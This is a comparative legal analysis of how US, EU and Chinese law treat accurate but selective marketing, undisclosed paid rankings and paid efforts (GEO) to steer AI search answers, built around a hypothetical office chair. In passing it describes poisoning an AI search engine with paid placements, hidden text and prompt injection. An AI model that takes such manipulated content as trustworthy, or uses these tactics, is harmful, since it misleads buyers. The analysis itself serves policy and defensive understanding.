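Chinese law comes closest to naming selective truth. The Consumer Rights Protection Law requires sellers' information about quality and performance to be true and complete. In a 2022 interpretation of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, the Supreme People's Court listed one-sided promotion or comparison as a practice that can count as misleading publicity if it deceives the public. A page that compares chairs only on the two criteria that ErgoChair wins fits that description well. Applying the American or European rules to the same page would take a longer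 argument about the impression it gives readers.

### Promotion that hides who paid

A seller who uses an agency's accounts can break the law without misleading anyone about the chair. The FTC's Endorsement Guides require endorsers to disclose any connection with the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that would affect the weight it gives the endorsement. A 2023 revision added that advertising agencies and reputation managers may be liable for endorsements they knew or should have known were deceptive. An agency that publishes an unlabelled ranking for a client can therefore be liable along with the client. The guides explain how the FTC interprets Section 5 and carry no penalties themselves.

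A binding FTC rule on reviews, in force since October 2024, prohibits a company from passing off a site it controls as a source of independent opinions about a category that includes its own products. This covers the self-ranking listicle if ErgoChair publishes it under a neutral name. If ErgoChair's agency owns the account, this part of the rule may not apply, and the FTC would have to rely on Section 5 of the FTC Act.

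The same rule also bars a company from representing that the review section of its site shows most or all of the reviews it received while suppressing the negative ones. The FTC had already acted against this practice in 2022, when the clothing retailer Fashion Nova agreed to pay $4.2 million to settle allegations that it had automatically posted reviews with four or five stars and held back the rest. The case didn't depend on any review being fake. The selection resembles that in the thirty-test example, but the case depended on Fashion Nova's control of the whole collection of reviews, and no seller controls all the pages about its chair.

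In the EU, the directive lists practices that are always unfair, whatever their effect on buyers. One is editorial content in the media that a trader has paid for without making that clear. Another is a trader falsely giving the impression that it isn't acting as a trader. A placement in a trade magazine clearly falls under the first, and an agency's account with a journalistic name probably falls under at least one of them.

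The list also includes search results that don't disclose paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. This concerns payments to whoever provides the search function, so it doesn't ban paid GEO like ErgoChair's, where the money goes to an agency and the engine receives nothing. In letters sent in 2013, the FTC likewise asked American search companies to distinguish clearly the results that someone had paid them to show. Neither was written for a market in which people pay outsiders to influence results that the engine treats as unpaid.

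According to Tang and colleagues, China's Advertising Law requires advertisements to be identifiable as such, and a 2024 enforcement guide applies this to online content that promotes a product without a label. The law also bans words such as "best" in most advertisements, so if a Chinese regulator classed a placement titled "The best office chairs of 2026" as an advertisement, the title alone could be unlawful.

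After the consumer-rights broadcast of March 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign against the misuse of AI applications. The bulletin for the campaign's second phase classed malicious GEO marketing as data poisoning. According to Tang and colleagues, the regulators' actions target individual vendors and articles and don't describe the operations that produce placements on a large scale. "Poisoning" naturally describes an invented product, but the term is strained when applied to a signed, accurate page that leaves out the foam. The older rules on labelling and one-sided promotion suit that page better.

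### American law on answers that a model wrote

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It doesn't protect anyone who is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A list of links is plainly protected. A generator writes its own sentences from other people's pages, so it seems to be both passing on their information and helping to create new information.

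During the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and so might not be protected by Section 230. The Court decided the case on other grounds. Through 2025, no federal appeals court had decided whether Section 230 protects AI answers.

The closest older decision favours operators. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search excerpt had placed the words "indecency with a child" beside the name of Colin O'Kroley, who had nothing to do with that offence. The words and the name came from a document about several court cases, and Google's software had left out the text between them. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because this automated trimming didn't make it the author. The more closely a generator follows its sources, the more its operator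 can rely on this reasoning, so an answer that only repeats true statements from other people's pages is probably easier to defend than an invented one, even if the selection badly misleads the reader.

Even if Section 230 didn't apply, Alice would still need a legal claim. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to pick and eat wild ones. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. If a court treated an AI answer like a book, Alice's claim over a chair would be unlikely to succeed. She could argue that an operator is closer to an author than to a publisher, since its own system wrote the text.

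American cases about AI answers have mostly been defamation suits, and defamation requires a false statement. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after a journalist got a ChatGPT answer describing the host as accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and didn't believe the claim. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over a false claim in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company. That case was still pending in late 2025.

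*Battle v. Microsoft* is the closest case to one about a misleading answer made of true statements. Bing combined details about Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with details about Jeffrey Battle, who had been convicted of a crime. Most of the details were true of one man or the other. In 2024 a federal court sent the case to arbitration, so it did not rule on whether Microsoft was liable for combining them.

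### Two German courts, four days apart

LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, gave the clearest ruling so far that an AI answer counts as the operator's own statement. Google's autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam" after a publishing house's name. The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and accused the publisher and one of its companies of subscription traps and other dubious practices. The first source it cited, a law firm's article about other companies, didn't mention the publisher or its company.

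On 28 May 2026 the court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims. It pointed out that the overview had its own wording and structure, included advice to readers, and made claims found on none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the algorithms that produced them. German courts had limited the liability of ordinary search engines because people can't use the web without them and because an operator can't check every page. LG München I thought neither reason applied, because people can manage without AI Overviews and Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it.

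Google also argued that users know they should check the links. The court answered that an overview makes sense by itself, and compared the overview's readers with people who read only a newspaper's front page. It added that the feature would be of little use if everyone had to check every link.

The injunction is provisional. In June, Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) that it would appeal. At the end of July, Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* listed the injunction as in force.

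Four days after the Munich ruling, the Berlin court LG Berlin II took a very different view in its *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026). A perfume company had objected to AI answers that named cheap imitations of its brands and linked to their sellers. Its complaint was mainly about the use of its trademarks, so the case didn't depend on whether the answers were true. Under EU trademark law, a company uses a mark only if it has some control over the use and makes it in its own commercial communication. The court held that the search operator neither steers the content of the answers nor appears to be advertising through them, and that it merely provides the technical means for presenting content from other websites.

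The court also rejected the claims under unfair-competition law. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, describes Berlin's approach as closer to how AI search works in practice. The decisions don't formally conflict, since one concerns a company's reputation and the other mainly the use of a trademark. But their descriptions of the operator are hard to reconcile. LG München I emphasised that only Google can influence the system, while LG Berlin II emphasised that the operator doesn't steer the text. Both descriptions are partly right, because an operator designs the system but doesn't choose the individual sentences.

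The perfume company said expressly that it wasn't complaining about a failure to act after a warning, so the Berlin ruling doesn't settle what an operator must do after receiving notice of a problem. LG München I thought a duty to check an answer might begin only with such a notice, but it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations.

### What the rulings mean for a true answer

Alice could not use the Munich ruling, because the right it protects belongs to the company that an answer describes. A rival of ErgoChair could try to use it, for example if an answer correctly reported Rival B's product recall but left out ErgoChair's. LG München I restated the German rule that a company must normally put up with true statements about itself, even harmful ones, so Rival B would have to challenge the implied claim that ErgoChair has had no recall.

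The publishers also wanted to stop Google from suggesting that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. Neither overview contained that statement, and the court refused the request. Under German law, an implied claim is unlawful only if it is factual and readers can't avoid inferring it. Otherwise speakers would have to anticipate and reject every possible conclusion in advance, which the court considered too great a restriction on free expression.

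Few selective answers would fail this test. A reader of "the frame has a ten-year warranty" may well conclude that the seat will last, but the sentence doesn't require that conclusion. "ErgoChair is the only one of the three with no recall" would fail, but that sentence is itself false.

The check that LG München I expects of operators has the same limitation. It compares the answer with its sources, which is essentially a test of faithfulness, and Alice's answer passes. Google told The Decoder (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026) that its overviews are designed to reflect information that already exists on the web. This was a poor defence in Munich, where no linked page contained the claim, but it would be accurate for Alice's answer.

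The ruling could even discourage useful warnings. Google had to prove that claims seriously damaging the publishers' reputation were true, and the court didn't accept reviews by unknown customers as enough. Suppose ErgoChair complains about the sentence "The seat goes flat within a year". If the only source is an anonymous hobbyist, the operator may be unable to prove it. An operator that wanted only to avoid lawsuits would delete the warning, since leaving it out damages nobody's reputation.

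Clear attribution might reduce a provider's responsibility for an AI answer. *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen* (Oster and Busch, 2026), a legal opinion for Germany's media regulators, concludes that AI answers are usually the provider's own content, because the model condenses and mixes its sources in new wording. It allows an exception when users can clearly see that the engine is only reproducing what someone else said. An answer such as "One tester reports that his seat went flat after a year" would come closer to that exception.

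A Frankfurt decision of September 2025 is consistent with the Munich court's treatment of implied claims. A doctors' association objected under competition law to an AI Overview about an operation. The court accepted in principle that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct other providers, but found that this one was not false when read as a whole. Reading the whole answer protected the search engine's operator here, whereas in advertising law the net impression usually helps the person suing.

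EU consumer law doesn't always require a false statement, but it covers only practices connected with promoting or selling a product. In the 2013 *RLvS* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the directive on unfair commercial practices couldn't be used against a newspaper publisher over articles that promoted its sponsors' products. An operator that receives nothing from ErgoChair is further removed from the sale than that publisher was. If the operator took a commission on each chair, the argument that the directive doesn't apply to it would be much weaker.

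China's 2023 measures on generative AI services make providers responsible as producers of the content their systems generate, so providers can't easily claim to be mere intermediaries. The measures don't define when a true answer becomes misleading because of what it omits.

### EU rules on how engines rank

EU law also requires search engines to publish a description of the main factors that determine ranking and their relative importance, under Article 5 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation. If a website can pay the search engine to influence its rank, the description must explain how. The consumer directive imposes a similar duty but exempts search engines because this regulation already covers them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of an effort to simplify digital law.

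Oster and Busch, writing in June 2026, apply the transparency rules to how an AI search engine selects and orders the pages it links to, because those pages are other people's content. They see a gap for the answer itself, which is the provider's own content. The EU's Digital Services Act limits the liability of intermediaries for information that users provide, which doesn't describe an AI answer, and many of its procedures were written with intermediaries in mind.

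Alice would not have learned from a general description of ranking factors that the year-long test came eleventh. The regulation also lets search engines withhold details that people could use to manipulate the results. This exception is sensible, but it means the law requires roughly what the companies already publish for website owners.

### What Google's spam policy forbids

Platforms can enforce their rules faster than courts can act, and without anyone having to prove harm. On 15 May 2026, Google changed the opening definition in its spam policies. It now defines spam as techniques used to "deceive users or manipulate our Search systems" into featuring content prominently, including attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. Google's changelog, quoted in PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, describes the change as a clarification.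 Ticong (2026) likewise reports in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that Google says it already enforced these rules.

The word "or" matters. A technique can count as spam because it manipulates the system, even if it deceives nobody. Several of the specific rules apply equally to true content:

- Hidden text breaks the rules whatever it contains, so the hobbyist's concealed line about durability would be a violation.
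- Generating many unoriginal pages mainly to manipulate rankings is a violation even if every page is accurate. The policy specifically mentions spreading them over several sites to disguise the scale.
- Paying for an article with a link that passes ranking credit is a violation, as is sending someone a free chair in exchange for a review with such a link. Either becomes acceptable if the link has a tag marking it as sponsored or telling Google not to count it.
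- Publishing a third party's article on a well-regarded site mainly to exploit that site's ranking is also against the policy.

ErgoChair's own page, which doesn't mention the foam, breaks none of these rules. Google asks website owners for visible, original pages with clear titles, and the policy doesn't require sellers to mention defects.

The paid placement is harder to judge. The rules about paid articles mostly concern links, because links used to raise a page's rank. A placement can influence a generator just by naming the product, so an agency can leave out the link and avoid those rules. The rule about borrowed reputation exempts advertorials meant for a publication's own readers. It also exempts forums and other sites built for users' posts, where many agencies publish. Google could still use the general definition of spam, since it reserves the right to act against any kind it detects.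 But then it would have to decide when ordinary promotion becomes manipulation, and the policy gives little guidance on that.

The consequences also depend on where the reader lives. Outside the European Economic Area, Google may impose a manual penalty on a page that exploits its host site's reputation. Inside it, Google may instead rank that part of the site separately from the rest. In either case, no one informs readers who have already seen an answer based on the page.

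The policy also restricts people who might detect the problem, because Google treats automated queries without its express permission as spam, even when they are used to check rankings. An outsider who ran a few thousand automated searches to audit answers about chairs would violate the same policy as the agency. Wen and colleagues estimate that an audit through paid APIs would cost $50 to $300, but an API may not give the same answers as the public product. They therefore propose that operators give auditors controlled access and summary data about which sites are eligible for retrieval. They compare this proposal with the supervised test programmes that Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires.

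Other operators have less detailed rules. Microsoft's guidelines for website owners forbid prompt injection and warn that it can get a site demoted or removed from Bing, but this ban covers only commands to the model. OpenAI's and Perplexity's guidance for website owners is mainly about letting in their crawlers. An engine that buys results from an outside search provider may also benefit from that provider's spam filters, but this protection depends on the provider's policy.

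### Proposals for a duty to disclose

Wen and colleagues want policymakers to extend the FTC's disclosure rules to AI search, so that undisclosed commercial influence within an answer can count as deceptive marketing. Oster and Busch propose that German law create a separate category for AI search engines. Operators would be responsible for their own content and could not discriminate against journalistic sites. They would also have to cite and link their sources and explain how they select them.

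The main objection to labels on answers is that nobody can apply them reliably. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 answers depend on a hidden paid placement. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others would label 40 answers correctly and about 48 incorrectly. Critics also argue that a label lowers trust whether or not the content is true, so the operators of the 48 wrongly labeled answers would lose credibility unfairly. On this view, platforms should concentrate on fighting spam.

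Wen and colleagues reply that unreliable detection is a reason to label commercial influence narrowly, but not to leave it invisible. If the operator labels only answers with clear signals such as sponsorship markup, and 5 of the 50 placements carry such a signal, it labels about 5 answers, nearly all correctly, and misses 45.

That reply addresses the complaint about false alarms but leaves a large gap, which the operator can't close alone. The client, the agency and the publisher know about a payment, and the law already requires them to disclose it in most cases. A workable rule would require them to add a machine-readable disclosure to the page and require the operator to include that disclosure in the answer. The operator would then be at fault only for dropping a disclosure it had received. The rule's effect would depend mainly on whether regulators pursued agencies that left the disclosure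 out.

Even a perfect label would not mention the foam, and a seller's own page on its own site needs no label at all.

### One chair under three sets of rules

Suppose ErgoChair knows from returns that its chair's seat goes flat within a year. Its product page has the heading "Built to last" above the frame warranty and doesn't mention the seat. Its agency publishes an unlabelled ranking, "The best office chairs of 2026", through an account that looks like a consumer magazine. The ranking uses accurate scores for back support and warranty. An AI search engine draws on both pages and recommends the chair to Alice, and nothing in the pages or the answer is false.

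| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product page | Probably deceptive, because of the net impression | Probably misleading despite accurate facts, and by omission | Probably misleading as one-sided promotion |
| Agency's ranking | Undisclosed connection, for which client and agency may both be liable | Probably on the list of practices that are always unfair | Unlawful if the authorities class it as unlabelled advertising, and "best" is a further problem |
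| Engine's answer | Probably no liability, with or without Section 230 | Perhaps the operator's own content, but no clear rule against the omission | The operator's responsibility as producer, but no clear rule against the omission |

If ErgoChair removed the heading "Built to last", the American case against its product page would become much weaker, because the page might then merely omit information about durability. The European case would weaken less, because a court could still find that buyers of an office chair need to know that the seat fails within a year. In China, the duty to give complete information would still apply.

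If the agency added "Paid for by ErgoChair" to its ranking, most objections to the disguise would disappear in all three places. The choice of criteria could still mislead buyers about which chair is best overall, but a ranking that openly uses two criteria and names its sponsor is hard to challenge. The engine might also repeat the order without the sponsor's name. If it did, the author would have complied with the disclosure rules, and the operator would probably have broken no clear rule either.

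Alice's best claim may concern the defect itself rather than the AI search answer. EU law requires goods to be as durable as buyers can reasonably expect of their type and makes sellers liable for at least two years, so she could ask for a repair or a replacement when the foam fails. In the United States, she could rely on the implied warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, unless the seller has validly excluded it. In China, a court that found the seller's silence fraudulent could award her three times the price in addition to a refund. She would have to notice the defect and pursue the seller in each case, but would not have to prove how an AI search engine chose its pages.
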